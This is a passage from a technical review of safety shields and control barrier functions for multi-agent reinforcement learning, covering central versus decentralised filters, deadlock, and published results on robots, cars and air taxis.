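The experiments used four grid maps, each with two agents that chose from five moves and had to reach their own targets. Raising the penalty for collisions did not make independent learners safe, and on two maps a large enough penalty led the agents to give up on their targets. A stronger algorithm, CQ-learning, in which agents take account of each other only where conflicts arise, still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in evaluation, depending on the map. Adding the central shield eliminated these collisions and improved average rewards on three of the four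 maps. With the shield, the agents needed about 28 steps instead of 43 on the MIT map, but 12 instead of 11 on the Pentagon map. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable, but they prove nothing about convergence.

They could not synthesise a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. They also judged a central shield infeasible for another task with four agents, and used factorised shields instead. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) cite these experiments as a failure with two agents, but the two-agent shields worked.

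The limit is low because a shield enumerates combinations, while the quadratic program handles them with formulas. The table compares the two for agents with five moves each on a grid of 100 cells.

| Agents | Pair conditions | Joint actions | Joint positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 6 | 625 | 100 million |
| 10 | 45 | 9,765,625 | 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 190 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 10⁴⁰ |

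A full table for two agents has 250,000 combinations of position and action, and one for four agents has 62.5 billion. A coarse abstraction such as the signed distance reduces the number of positions but not the number of joint actions. Xiao and colleagues reduce the computation by merging the shields of nearby agents and splitting them again when the agents move apart. When all the agents gather in one place, this method produces a single central shield, which requires the most computation.

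### Why exact reachability does not scale

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability would give a team the largest possible safe set in continuous state spaces, as the shield's fixed-point loop does in finite ones. Its value function V(x) is the lowest future value of h from joint state x, like Li and Azizan's safety value but without discounting and under the best possible controller. The safe set contains the states where V(x) ≥ 0. A filter based on V intervenes only when the proposed action would take the team out of this set, so Xu and colleagues call it the least restrictive kind.

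The standard way to compute V starts by setting V = h at every point of a grid over the state space. The algorithm then repeatedly replaces V(x) with the smaller of h(x) and the largest V that any action can reach after a short time step. As the time step shrinks, the result approaches the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

The problem is the size of the grid, since k points along each of d dimensions make kᵈ points in total. The car model of Xu and colleagues has five state variables, which are two position coordinates, heading, speed and steering angle. With 50 points per variable, a grid for one car has 312.5 million points and takes up 1.25 gigabytes at four bytes per point. A grid for two cars has about 98 quadrillion points and needs about 390,000 terabytes. If only the distance between the cars matters, describing one car's position and heading relative to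 the other removes three variables. This reduces the grid for one pair of cars to about 3 terabytes.

Computing that table once and applying it to every pair would not certify a larger team. Each entry shows that two cars have a way to avoid each other, but different pairs may need contradictory actions. Suppose three cars drive in a line. The rear car may be able to avoid the middle one only if the middle car keeps its speed, while the middle car must brake to avoid the one in front. The three cars together are then unsafe, even though each pair is safe on its own. The programs of Gadipudi and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues avoid this conflict because one joint action, standing still or braking, satisfies all their pair conditions at once. For robots that set their own velocity, this excludes no safe states, because every state with h ≥ 0 is certified. For the cars, fixing the backup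 policy in advance can exclude states from which another manoeuvre, such as swerving, would keep everyone safe.

### Failures, lost messages and deadlock

A central filter must receive every agent's state and proposed action at each step, then send each agent its corrected action. Gadipudi and colleagues' optimisation took 16.9 ms for twenty agents, a third of the control period, not counting the time to gather the states. The certificate covers only actions that have passed through the filter, so the whole team loses its protection if the central computer fails.

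As a precaution, each robot can stop when no command arrives. If all robots set their own velocities and all of them stop, they remain safe. If only one robot misses its command, stopping can itself cause a violation. Suppose one robot follows another with h = 2 cm and a gain of 1 per second. The leader is commanded to drive away at 1 m/s, so the filter allows the follower 1.02 m/s. If the leader's command is lost and it stops, the follower advances 5.1 cm in a step of 0.05 seconds and h falls to −3.1 cm, even though the joint action would have been safe if both robots had carried it out. A margin can absorb an occasional lapse like this. In the velocity-controlled version of Gadipudi and colleagues, two robots touch only when h reaches −20 cm. Moving the calculation onto the robots does not in itself remove the dependence on messages, since the decentralised filter of Xu and colleagues also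 assumes reliable communication without delay.

Deadlock is a state in which all agents are safe but at least some of them will never reach their goals. It can occur even when every computer and every message works. The two robots on the line deadlock if each keeps trying to drive past the other. They close the gap at a speed equal to h, so h shrinks as 0.5e⁻ᵗ and both robots slow down as they approach. They come to rest at positions 0.25 and 1.25, exactly 1 apart. Every condition is still met, and the certificate would hold for as long as the robots stayed there.

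Two robots that meet on a line cannot pass each other, but robots can also deadlock in an open hall. For a single pair, the filter's correction points along the line between the two centres. If the robots meet exactly head-on, neither their proposed velocities nor the corrections have a sideways component, so they stop with free space on both sides. A small sideways push is enough to separate them. Other deadlocks are harder to escape, because quadratic programs with barrier conditions can create stable resting points away from the goal, and the system returns to these after a small push. Gadipudi and colleagues cite work on this by Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2021), and add a sideways component to the reference controller used in training.

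The central computer has all the information it needs to resolve a deadlock, for instance by ordering one robot to reverse. The filter doesn't use this information to resolve deadlocks because its objective is only to stay close to the actions proposed at the current step. The policy or a separate planner must still get the robots to their goals. Xu and colleagues point out that filters which model cars as larger than they are remove the space for passing in narrow lanes, which lowers throughput and can cause deadlocks.

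Safety measurements alone don't reveal this problem. In Gadipudi and colleagues' hardest training scenes, which had three robots and four obstacles, only 95% of the robots reached their goals under the filter. They attribute the shortfall to the scenes, where obstacles can leave only a narrow gap, but don't report how much of it was permanent deadlock and how much was slow progress.

### What a central controller keeps

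Despite these weaknesses, a central controller can use every joint action that the certificate allows. In the two-robot example, suppose that each velocity can range from −1 to +1. The central condition u₂ − u₁ ≥ −0.5 allows about 72% of all velocity combinations. If the robots instead agree on equal responsibility shares, the left robot must keep u₁ ≤ 0.25 and the right robot u₂ ≥ −0.25, whatever the other does. Only 39% of the combinations satisfy both rules, so the agreement rules out almost half of the joint actions that the central condition allows. For example, the right robot can no longer move away at full speed while the left robot follows at full speed.

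A similar case arises in the corridor when blue stands directly to the left of orange. The safety requirement of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues lets both agents move right together, with blue entering the cell that orange leaves, but forbids blue to move right if orange stays. A central shield can distinguish these cases because it receives both choices before either agent moves. An agent that has to decide without knowing the other's choice must wait, unless the other has promised to move.

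## Dividing collision avoidance among agents with limited braking

With barrier functions, two agents can split responsibility for avoiding a collision by each taking a fixed share of what their joint barrier condition allows. If neither exceeds its share, the condition holds, and neither has to know what the other is about to do.

### Splitting a pair condition

The two robots on the line may close their gap by at most 0.5 per second. If they split this allowance equally, the left robot keeps u₁ ≤ 0.25 and the right robot keeps u₂ ≥ −0.25. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives the pair condition, u₂ − u₁ ≥ −0.5.

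If the policies propose +1 and −1, the two separate filters output +0.25 and −0.25, as the central filter did. But the separate filters are more restrictive than the central one when one robot is already moving out of the other's way. Suppose the policies propose +1 and +0.6. Both robots then drive to the right, the gap shrinks at only 0.4 per second, and a central filter would leave both velocities unchanged. The right robot's own filter also leaves +0.6 unchanged. But the left robot's filter cannot assume that the right robot will move away, so it cuts +1 to +0.25. The gap now grows, and the left robot unnecessarily loses three quarters of its speed.

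The same safety proof holds for any two nonnegative shares that add up to one. If the left robot gets the whole allowance, it can drive at 0.5, and the right robot must not approach.

For robots that command acceleration, equal shares can exceed what the weaker robot is able to deliver. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* builds the braking ability of both robots into the pair's barrier function,

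h = √(2(b₁ + b₂)(d − D)) − w,

where d is the distance between the robots, D the distance they must keep, w the speed at which they approach each other, and b₁ and b₂ their acceleration limits. The square root is the highest closing speed that the two can still bring to zero in time if both brake fully. With limits of 4 and 1 m/s² and 10 metres to spare, it is 10 m/s.

Near that speed, the pair condition requires a certain total braking from the two robots. If the total is 4 m/s², equal shares assign 2 m/s² to each robot, which is more than the weaker one can deliver. The paper therefore divides the condition in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, so the stronger robot brakes at 3.2 m/s² and the weaker one at 0.8 m/s². With this split, each robot can deliver its share whenever the two can deliver the total together. Xu and colleagues attribute the same rule to *Safety Barrier Certificates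 for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017).

A robot still needs to know its neighbour's relative position, relative velocity and acceleration limit. It can measure position and velocity with its own sensors, but not the acceleration limit. It has to infer the limit from the neighbour's type, receive it by radio or, in the variant that the 2016 paper prefers, estimate it from how the neighbour moves.

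Two agents that know each other's proposed actions don't need fixed shares. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025), both agents in a pair solve the same two-agent program, and each carries out its own part of the solution. With the proposals +1 and +0.6, both robots would find that no correction is necessary. However, each agent must know the other's proposal at every step, whereas fixed shares require no such exchange.

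### Three ways for the split to fail

The proportional rule assumes that the barrier function already accounts for braking. Many filters use a plain distance margin instead and limit how much of it the agents may use up in one step. This limit does not account for speed, so the filter can trigger braking too late.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 10 m/s, with control steps of 0.1 seconds and λ = 0.2. The car covers 1 metre per step, and the margin may shrink by 20% per step. The condition therefore doesn't require braking until the margin falls to about 5 metres, where 20% of it is 1 metre. But with brakes of 6 m/s², the car needs 10²/(2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 metres to stop. If it brakes fully from 5 metres, it is still travelling at 6.3 m/s when the margin runs out.

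This filter lacks recursive feasibility. Gentle braking meets the condition at one step, but even full braking violates it at the next, so the quadratic program has no solution. A smaller λ would help. With λ = 0.06, the car first has to brake at 16.7 metres and must then lose 6% of its speed per step, which at 10 m/s is just within the limit of 6 m/s². But 16.7 metres is twice the stopping distance, and a faster car would need an even smaller λ.

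The split can also fail even when each agent keeps to its share. In continuous time, dh/dt is a sum of one term per robot, so halving the allowance is exact, but the change in distance over a finite step is not such a sum. Xu and colleagues found this problem in an earlier method by Chen, Singletary and Ames, in which each robot predicts the other's position under a fixed backup manoeuvre and keeps its distance from that position.

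Suppose the two robots must stay at least 4 metres apart and their predicted positions are 6 metres apart. Together they may use up 2 metres, or 1 metre each. The left robot moves 2 metres towards the other and 3 metres north. Its distance from the other's predicted position is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres, so it has used exactly its share. The right robot also moves 2 metres inwards and 3 metres north, so it has kept to its share too. But because both swerved north, they are now only 2 metres apart.

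A third problem arises when an agent has several neighbours. Suppose three robots are in a row, and each can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s². The condition for the rear pair requires a relative braking of at least 1 m/s², and the condition for the front pair at least 2 m/s². With equal shares, the middle robot must accelerate by at least 0.5 m/s² to get away from the robot behind and brake by at least 1 m/s² because of the robot in front, which it can't do at the same time. The shares alone cause this conflict, since a central filter would find a solution that keeps all three robots safe, for instance by having the rear robot brake at 2 m/s² and the middle one at 1 m/s² while the front robot accelerates at 1 m/s².

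In other cases the conditions conflict even for a central controller. Wang and colleagues note that the set of permitted joint actions may become empty as the swarm grows, so they combine their filter with an emergency braking manoeuvre that they say is always feasible. Kushwaha and Biron list building multi-agent barriers from smaller ones among the field's open problems.

### The Backup-Horizon CBF

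The central car filter of Xu and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses the Backup-Horizon control barrier function (BH-CBF). Their main result is a version that each car computes for itself, with braking to a standstill as a common reference. Each car's share limits how far it may depart from that reference.

As in the central filter, the **backup policy** is for every car to brake fully along its own route. Three of its properties matter for the division: it never exceeds the car's limits, it can be predicted by any other car that knows the car's state and route because it depends only on these, and it brings the car to rest in a known number of steps. From 50 km/h, with brakes of 6 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds, the theorem needs a prediction of 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Nothing moves after that, so a finite calculation covers all future time.

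The **backup value** B is again the smallest margin that would occur if all cars started braking now. The margins are calculated from the actual car rectangles and map lines, with a required clearance of 10 cm between cars and 2 cm from the lane edge.

The **certified set** contains the joint states in which all cars are safe now and every backup value is at least zero. The car approaching a stationary one at 10 m/s leaves this set when it is about 8.3 metres away, so the filter has to act before then.

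To divide the pair condition, each car computes where both cars would be t steps ahead if they braked now. Let dₜ be the gap between the two rectangles at that moment and ε the required clearance. The pair may use up

ηₜ = dₜ − ε − (1 − λ)B

of the gap by doing something other than braking. If B is 2 metres and λ is 0.5, then at the moment when the braking cars would be closest, the budget is 1 metre. At a moment when they would have a margin of 6 metres, it is 5 metres. The cars therefore have more freedom wherever the braking paths are far apart.

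Each car may use a share ρ of this budget, and the two shares add up to one. Crucially, both cars measure their budget use along the same direction, which they fix in advance. The gap between the two braking rectangles is largest in this direction, so it is perpendicular to a line that separates them. No corner of a car's rectangle may move more than ρηₜ towards the other car along this direction, measured from the closest corner of its braking position.

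In the example of the two robots that swerved to the same side, the fixed direction runs from west to east. Each robot had a share of 1 metre but moved 2 metres in that direction. Both moves would break the rule, because sideways movement no longer counts in the robots' favour.

In the proof for a pair, the first car closes the gap along the fixed direction by at most ρηₜ and the second by at most (1 − ρ)ηₜ, so the gap is still at least dₜ − ηₜ = ε + (1 − λ)B. The true distance between two rectangles is never smaller than their gap along any one direction. The margin is therefore at least (1 − λ)B at every future step, so the next backup value is also at least (1 − λ)B.

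Any division of the budget is safe, but some divisions waste part of it. A car driving away from its neighbour does not need half of the budget, so Xu and colleagues give more to the car that has the other ahead of it. When one car follows another, both 4.6 metres long and with 15 metres between their centres, the rear car receives 81% and the front car 19%.

### What the theorems promise

Xu and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the decentralised filter has the same guarantee as the central one. Cars that start in the certified set and always apply controls that meet their conditions never leave that set, and braking always meets those conditions.

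Each car can fall back on braking, whatever the other cars do. Braking along its route uses none of its budget with any neighbour, so it meets all its conditions at once. This resolves the conflict among the three robots in a row. The middle robot never has to accelerate to satisfy its share, because the robot behind has already planned for the possibility that the middle robot brakes.

At each control step, a car goes through the following procedure:

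1. It broadcasts its state and route and receives those of the others.
2. It predicts the braking path of every car that it could reach before both have stopped, and computes the budgets.
3. It solves a small quadratic program for the control closest to its policy's proposal, then checks the result against the exact conditions and repairs it if necessary, as the central filter does.
4. If no candidate passes, the car brakes along its route.

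Each car can check its own control without waiting for the others, since the broadcast states already fix all the numbers in its conditions.

Like the central theorem, this theorem assumes that the model is exact and that the team starts in the certified set. A car that joins later must not take the team out of that set. All cars must also cooperate, and their broadcasts must arrive reliably and without delay. Because the filter cannot work without these broadcasts, it is distributed in the terms of Garg and colleagues, although Xu and colleagues call it fully decentralised.

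A related method by Schildbach needs no communication between round agents because it keeps each agent behind the plane halfway between the two braking positions. Xu and colleagues show that their conditions reduce to this rule for identical discs with equal shares and λ = 1. The broadcast in their method also allows for rectangular cars that turn, unequal shares and a limit on how fast the margin shrinks.

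The BH-CBF is also closely related to model predictive shielding, which Zhang, Bastani and Kumar extended to multi-agent learning in 2019. That method simulates the policy's proposed action for one step and then the backup policy. If the backup would keep every agent safe from there, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the backup action. For λ = 1, the central BH-CBF filter applies the same test. When the test fails, shielding replaces the whole action, so a car may go from cruising to full braking because its proposed action was slightly too fast, while the filter looks for the nearest action that passes.

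### Four stages of evaluation

Xu and colleagues tested the method in a traffic simulator on maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, with 16 cars at the roundabout and 12 at the intersection. The speed limit was 50 km/h. The simulator uses the same discretised model and 0.1-second time step that the theorems assume, so the experiments can reveal programming errors and show how efficient the filter is, but they cannot show how the filter performs when a real car deviates from the model. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers the 10 cm clearance in 0.01 seconds.

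**Stage 1** used the barrier only as a training reward. The policy lost reward in proportion to how far its proposed action violated the BH-CBF condition, and no filter corrected the action. Comparison policies trained with either a one-step barrier condition or a common rule that penalises a short time to collision. Each reward had ten policies, five from each map. The table gives their collisions per kilometre after training, still without a filter. Collisions include contact with a lane boundary, and a crash between two cars counts twice.

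| Safety reward in training | On the training map | On the other map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier condition | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| BH-CBF condition | 0.05 | 0.59 |

On the training map, the BH-CBF reward reduced collisions to one every 20 kilometres, with about the same number of cars reaching their exits per second. The one-step reward used the same margins and λ, so the improvement comes from looking ahead to a standstill. On the map not used in training, much of this gain disappeared, and cars collided once every 1.7 kilometres, almost twelve times as often. Training with a certificate's condition made the policies safer but did not guarantee safety.

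**Stage 2** applied filters to ten deliberately unsafe policies, which Xu and colleagues had taken from early in training. Each filter ran 60 times for one simulated minute, on both maps. All filters received the same proposals and used the same solver. Fallbacks are the number of switches to full braking per 1,000 car-steps, and throughput is the number of cars reaching their exit per second.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks | Throughput |
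|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Five filters with one-step conditions | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 each | – | 0.75 to 1.12 |
| Backup barrier, fixed horizon, equal split | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| BH-CBF with the older equal split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| BH-CBF, centralised | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
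| BH-CBF, decentralised | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The late-braking problem accounts for the collisions under the one-step filters. Every one followed a step at which the quadratic program had no solution. A one-step filter with the same exact rectangles still had 0.61 collisions per kilometre, so exact geometry didn't prevent them. A BH-CBF that approximated the cars by rounded shapes had no collisions, though it fell back on full braking about twice as often.

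The flaw in the older split also appeared in practice. In 4 of 60 runs, the cars reached a state where joint braking would have violated a margin. No crash followed, so a test that counted only collisions would have given this filter the same score as the one with a valid proof.

Model predictive shielding kept its guarantee throughout, but it switched cars to full braking twenty times as often as the BH-CBF did. The extra braking hardly affected throughput, though passengers would presumably notice it.

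Xu and colleagues conclude that centralisation brought no benefit. Their data support this for traffic of this kind, although the central filter accepts some joint actions that the shares rule out. The central filter fell back to braking more often only because it switches both cars of a pair to braking when their condition fails the exact check, while a car with its own filter switches only itself. The decentralised filter has a clearer advantage in computing time. Its average time per step rose from 3.3 milliseconds with 2 cars on the roundabout to 8.0 milliseconds with 50, assuming each car has its own processor. With 20 or more cars, the central filter took longer than the 100-millisecond control period. In denser traffic, the cars with separate filters drove up to 5% slower.

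**Stage 3** continued training the same ten unsafe policies on the familiar map and the unfamiliar one. A filter corrected every action, and the policy lost reward whenever the filter intervened. Each setting had 20 runs. Training with the BH-CBF filter, model predictive shielding or the fixed-horizon backup barrier produced no collisions, although the cars left the certified set in 19 of the 20 runs with the fixed-horizon barrier. Without a filter, the cars had 2.29 collisions per kilometre during training with the time-to-collision reward and 0.96 with the BH-CBF reward.

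Xu and colleagues then removed the filter to see what the policies had learned. Training under the BH-CBF had cut collisions from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, while policies trained with the time-to-collision reward and no filter only reached 0.59. Throughput rose from 0.86 to 1.02 cars per second, so these safer policies had not simply learned to stand still. Once restored, the filter changed 6.1% of their actions instead of 13.7%. Without it, they still collided once every 25 kilometres on average, so the team needs the filter to keep its guarantee.

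**Stage 4** compared the filtered policies with human drivers. Xu and colleagues selected 112 periods with only cars and vans from a drone dataset of traffic on the same roundabout. These periods contain 1,264 vehicles that drove 115 kilometres in total. In the simulation, a controlled vehicle replaced each human driver, entered at the same time and speed, and followed the same route.

No vehicles collided, and they stayed in the certified set at every step. The median journey took 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0. About 90% of the time saved came from the approach to the roundabout, where 2.0% of the controlled vehicles stopped before entering, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. The human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the controlled vehicles had the same chance at 1.4 seconds.

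Every vehicle ran the filter and knew the routes of all the others, which is why it could accept such small gaps. None shared the road with human drivers, pedestrians or cyclists. The filter doesn't encode the right of way, so a car on the roundabout sometimes had to brake for one that was entering. The ride was rougher, with a median jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times that of the human drivers.

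### When the agents cannot simply stop

Braking together resolves every conflict among the cars' pairwise conditions, but once all the agents have stopped, they may be unable to start again. With separate filters, no central computer can make one of them reverse. Wang and colleagues have each robot detect deadlocks and then add a small, consistent perturbation, which they compare to a traffic rule. The robots can get past each other if they all give way to the same side.

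In *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation*, Zinage, Jha and colleagues (2024) analyse deadlock through the quadratic program, whose output is the proposed action minus a weighted sum of the directions that the active constraints block. A robot is stuck when this sum exactly cancels the proposed action. To address this, their controller carries over part of its previous corrections. They borrow the idea from neural network training, where keeping some momentum from earlier steps can help an optimiser escape a poor resting point. They claim that the method reduces deadlocks, but not that it eliminates them.

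Some vehicles cannot stop safely. Choi and colleagues study winged air taxis that must fly at 30 m/s or faster. These aircraft can slow down by only 1 m/s² and turn by at most 0.1 radians per second, so they mostly avoid each other by turning. Turning away from one aircraft may mean turning towards another, and unlike the cars, which can all brake together, the aircraft have no manoeuvre that is certain to satisfy all pair conditions at once.

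Choi and colleagues use reachability analysis to compute the exact safe set for a single pair of aircraft. The state of one aircraft relative to the other has only five variables, and the computation took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They then place three aircraft so that each pair is in its safe set. Although all three try to avoid collisions, they come closer than the required distance. They started in what researchers call a leaky corner, a region inside the safe set of every pair but outside the safe set of the group. Finding these regions without analysing the whole group is an open problem.

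Choi and colleagues therefore look for a smaller, conflict-free region. Two agents are cooperatively safe if they can avoid each other by acting together, and safe in the worst case if one of them can avoid a collision whatever the other does. An agent has no conflict if it is cooperatively safe with every neighbour and safe in the worst case with all but at most one. The agent can then coordinate with that one neighbour, and all the others can keep clear by themselves.

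The proof covers one agent at a time, so it shows that agent A's neighbours can all avoid A, but not that they can avoid each other while doing so. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee extends only to pairs of agents.

They leave the rest to learning. The method has three layers:

- **The policy** learns to avoid crowded situations. Reachability analysis gives a distance beyond which any pair is safe in the worst case, about 1,400 metres for air taxis that must keep 670 metres apart. During training an agent loses reward when two or more others are within this distance and approaching. A single neighbour costs nothing, because the pair filter can deal with it.
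- **A priority rule** picks the neighbour with the smallest barrier value, which is the most urgent one.
- **The filter** corrects the agent's action with respect to that neighbour only.

Training starts without the filter or a required distance. Halfway through, the filter is turned on and the required distance increases step by step, because agents trained under the full restriction from the start tend to become overcautious.

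The method did well with small drones, which can stop. In simulations with eight drones crossing between two lines, all kept the required distance in 25 episodes. Violations occurred in 8.8% of the recorded data with a hand-designed barrier that ignores acceleration limits, and in 9.1% with a method that learns its barrier without a model of the drones. In a flight test, three drones using a policy trained with the filter passed through two shared waypoints in 13 seconds. With a policy trained without it, they took 25 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint during the flight and the drone had to fly round again.

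The results for air taxis were less clear-cut. Choi and colleagues simulated peak traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, with a required minimum distance of about 460 metres between aircraft. When eight aircraft merged into one corridor, the method reduced the share of near-collisions from 0.055% to 0.021% compared with a policy trained without safety measures, and cut the average travel time from 676 to 451 seconds. Where two corridors with 16 aircraft crossed, the aircraft again arrived much sooner, but near-collisions were almost unchanged, at 0.056% compared with 0.058%. Aircraft still broke the minimum distance in both scenarios, even though the pair certificate was exact.

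## Dividing a shield among agents with discrete actions

Two agents can't divide permission to enter a junction the way they can divide a speed allowance. Suppose each agent can wait or enter, and the only unsafe joint action is for both to enter at once. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) begins with an example of this form.

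A central shield permits three joint actions: both agents wait, only the first enters, or only the second enters. Under decentralised execution, each agent picks an action from its local mask, the set of actions it may take at that moment, without knowing the other's choice. One way to compute the masks permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does. Entering fails this test, so both masks contain only "wait" and neither agent ever enters. A better pair of masks lets the first agent wait or enter and makes the second wait, which permits two of the three joint actions.

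No pair of independent masks permits all three safe joint actions while preventing both agents from entering. Both masks would have to contain "enter", and independent masks permit every combination of an action from one with an action from the other. Likewise, if at most one of n agents may enter, only one mask can contain "enter", and all the other agents have to wait.

| Agents | Central shield | Best independent masks | Masks safe against any teammate action |
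|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| n | n + 1 | 2 | 1 |

The loss of permitted joint actions can be much larger. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) mention a rule that an even number of agents must choose a certain action. If ten agents have two actions each, a central shield permits 512 joint actions under this rule, but independent masks permit only one, because any agent with a free choice could make the number odd.

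Masks can change from one state to the next, so the right of way at a junction can pass from agent to agent until all of them have crossed. The difficulty is deciding in advance which agent has the right of way in each state.

### Shields for regions and groups

The first multi-agent shields avoided this problem by keeping some central control. To reduce computation, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give each region of the state space its own shield, which they call a factored shield. In their six-cell corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. Each shield monitors whichever agents are in its region, so it still compares their actions with each other.

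An agent that wants to cross a border asks to leave one shield and join the next. Suppose the orange agent in cell 4 wants to move to cell 3, where the blue agent intends to stay. The shield for cell 3 rejects the request to join, so the orange agent stays in cell 4, even if the shield for cell 4 would have let it leave. To make this safe, each shield's game includes the possibility that an agent asks to leave and cannot. A third agent therefore cannot move into cell 4 until the orange agent has left.

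ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested factored shields on the same four two-agent maps as their central shield, using blocks of 3 × 3 cells. The agents never collided but took slightly longer, for example 14 steps instead of 12 on the SUNY map. On the MIT map, the average reward fell from 74 to 38. Factored shields were also tested on two four-agent navigation tasks that were too large for a central shield. The agents never collided over 20,000 training episodes, whereas the same learning algorithm without shields caused 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other.

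*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* objects that the method saves computation only if few agents are ever in the same region. In a crowded region, the shield must cover every combination of the agents present.

Borders also cause delays. Xiao and colleagues point out that a shield with no information about the next region has to reject some safe moves. Their dynamic shields, which merge and split as agents meet and part, have no fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent could reach in the next k steps. The program computes a new shield when an old one expires or an agent is about to leave the states its shield covers.

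In simulations with known dynamics, teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions under dynamic shields. In the two tasks with 12 agents, a learner that relied only on collision penalties averaged 38 collisions in one and 44 in the other. When the shields used dynamics learned by a neural network, the reported safety rate stayed above 90% but below 100%.

Even with an exact model, a shield that looks only k steps ahead guarantees less than a full shield. The full fixed-point loop removes every state from which the agents cannot avoid an eventual violation, whereas the k-step game removes only those from which they cannot avoid one within k steps. If a vehicle will hit a wall in six steps even under full braking, a five-step shield still accepts its state, and the next shield then has no safe action. Xiao and colleagues claim safety at every step, but their proof does not show that each new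 shield has a safe action. *Compositional Shielding* raises the same objection in general terms. In the tests with known dynamics, the agents had a strong brake, which makes such states less likely.

### Decomposing a central shield

Melcer and colleagues were the first to remove communication altogether. They start with a finished central shield and identify two reasons why agents would need to communicate to use it. One is the junction problem, in which the safety of one agent's action depends on another's choice. The other is that the shield's next internal state may depend on actions that some agents cannot see. In their example, each agent controls one valve and sees only the water flowing through the others. An open valve may briefly let nothing through and so look closed. If the shield's next state depends on whether that valve was open, the other agents cannot tell which state the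 shield is in.

A decentralised shield therefore has to be Cartesian, meaning that the permitted joint actions form a full product, and unambiguous, meaning that every agent can work out the next shield state from what all of them observe. The algorithm builds such a shield as follows, for each shield state and each observation possible in it:

1. Pick any joint action that the central shield permits. Each agent's mask starts with its own part of that action.
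2. Take one agent and one action that is not yet in its mask. List all the joint actions that adding it would permit, given the other agents' current masks.
3. Add the action if the central shield permits every joint action on the list and the next shield state remains unambiguous. Otherwise reject it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every action of every agent.

At the junction, the algorithm might start with both agents waiting. Adding "enter" to the first agent's mask permits one new joint action, in which only that agent enters, so the algorithm accepts the addition. Adding "enter" to the second agent's mask would also permit both agents to enter at once, so the algorithm rejects this addition. The resulting pair of masks is the best possible, and the first agent has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way. If the algorithm had considered the second agent first, that agent would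 have received the right of way.

The theorem guarantees that the decomposed shield enforces everything the central shield enforces if every action is available in every state. If the central shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous, the decomposed shield is also as permissive as possible. Otherwise, its permissiveness depends on the arbitrary starting action and the order of the candidates, but every agent always has at least one permitted action. Melcer and colleagues do not search for the best decentralised shield directly, because related problems are undecidable.

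In one example, two agents have five moves each, giving 25 joint actions. A central collision shield permits an average of 23.30 of these per state, and the decomposed shield permits 22.07. This 5% reduction is averaged over all states, including the many in which the agents are far apart and no action needs to be forbidden. The average number of forbidden joint actions rises by 72%, from 1.70 to 2.93 per state. In a second task, in which two particles have momentum, the average number of permitted joint actions falls from 21.67 to 20.81.

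Melcer and colleagues then trained independent learners on the four maps, with fixed and random starting positions and ten random seeds each. Neither shield allowed a collision in the tests. On the ISR map with fixed starts, agents without a shield had 12.3 collisions per 100 episodes. Returns were mostly similar under the two shields, but on the Pentagon map with random starts they averaged 80.3 under the decomposed shield and 88.4 under the central one. With momentum and full observation, both shields gave the same returns, 91.6 from fixed starts and 94.6 from random ones.

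All these tests had two agents. The decomposition took less than 30 seconds, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the central shield. But that size grows exponentially with the number of agents. The central shield took about five minutes to compute and had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates. They also report writing several versions of their environment models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones. Decomposing a shield carries any such error into every agent's mask.

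### Guarantees in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding* computes a separate shield for each agent instead of a central one. Each shield comes from a small model that contains only the variables the agent observes and assumes the worst about everything else. On its own this often fails, as the paper shows with a line of ten cars. The front car accelerates and brakes at random. Each of the other nine has its own agent, which observes its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once a second. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

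The rearmost car can keep its gap within these limits without help. Each of the others may be hit from behind and can't prevent it. A collision brings both cars to an uncontrollable standstill, so the car in front can no longer control its own gap. No shield therefore exists for the cars ahead of the rearmost one.

The remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one component's proof may rely on another component's guarantee. The agents are ordered, and agent i guarantees a property φᵢ. Its shield must enforce φᵢ assuming that agents 1 to i − 1 keep their guarantees and that later agents may do anything. If every agent has such a shield and the shields are compatible, the team keeps all the guarantees. The reasoning is not circular, because each guarantee depends only on earlier ones. In the line of cars, the order runs from back to front, and each car relies on the one behind not to hit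 it.

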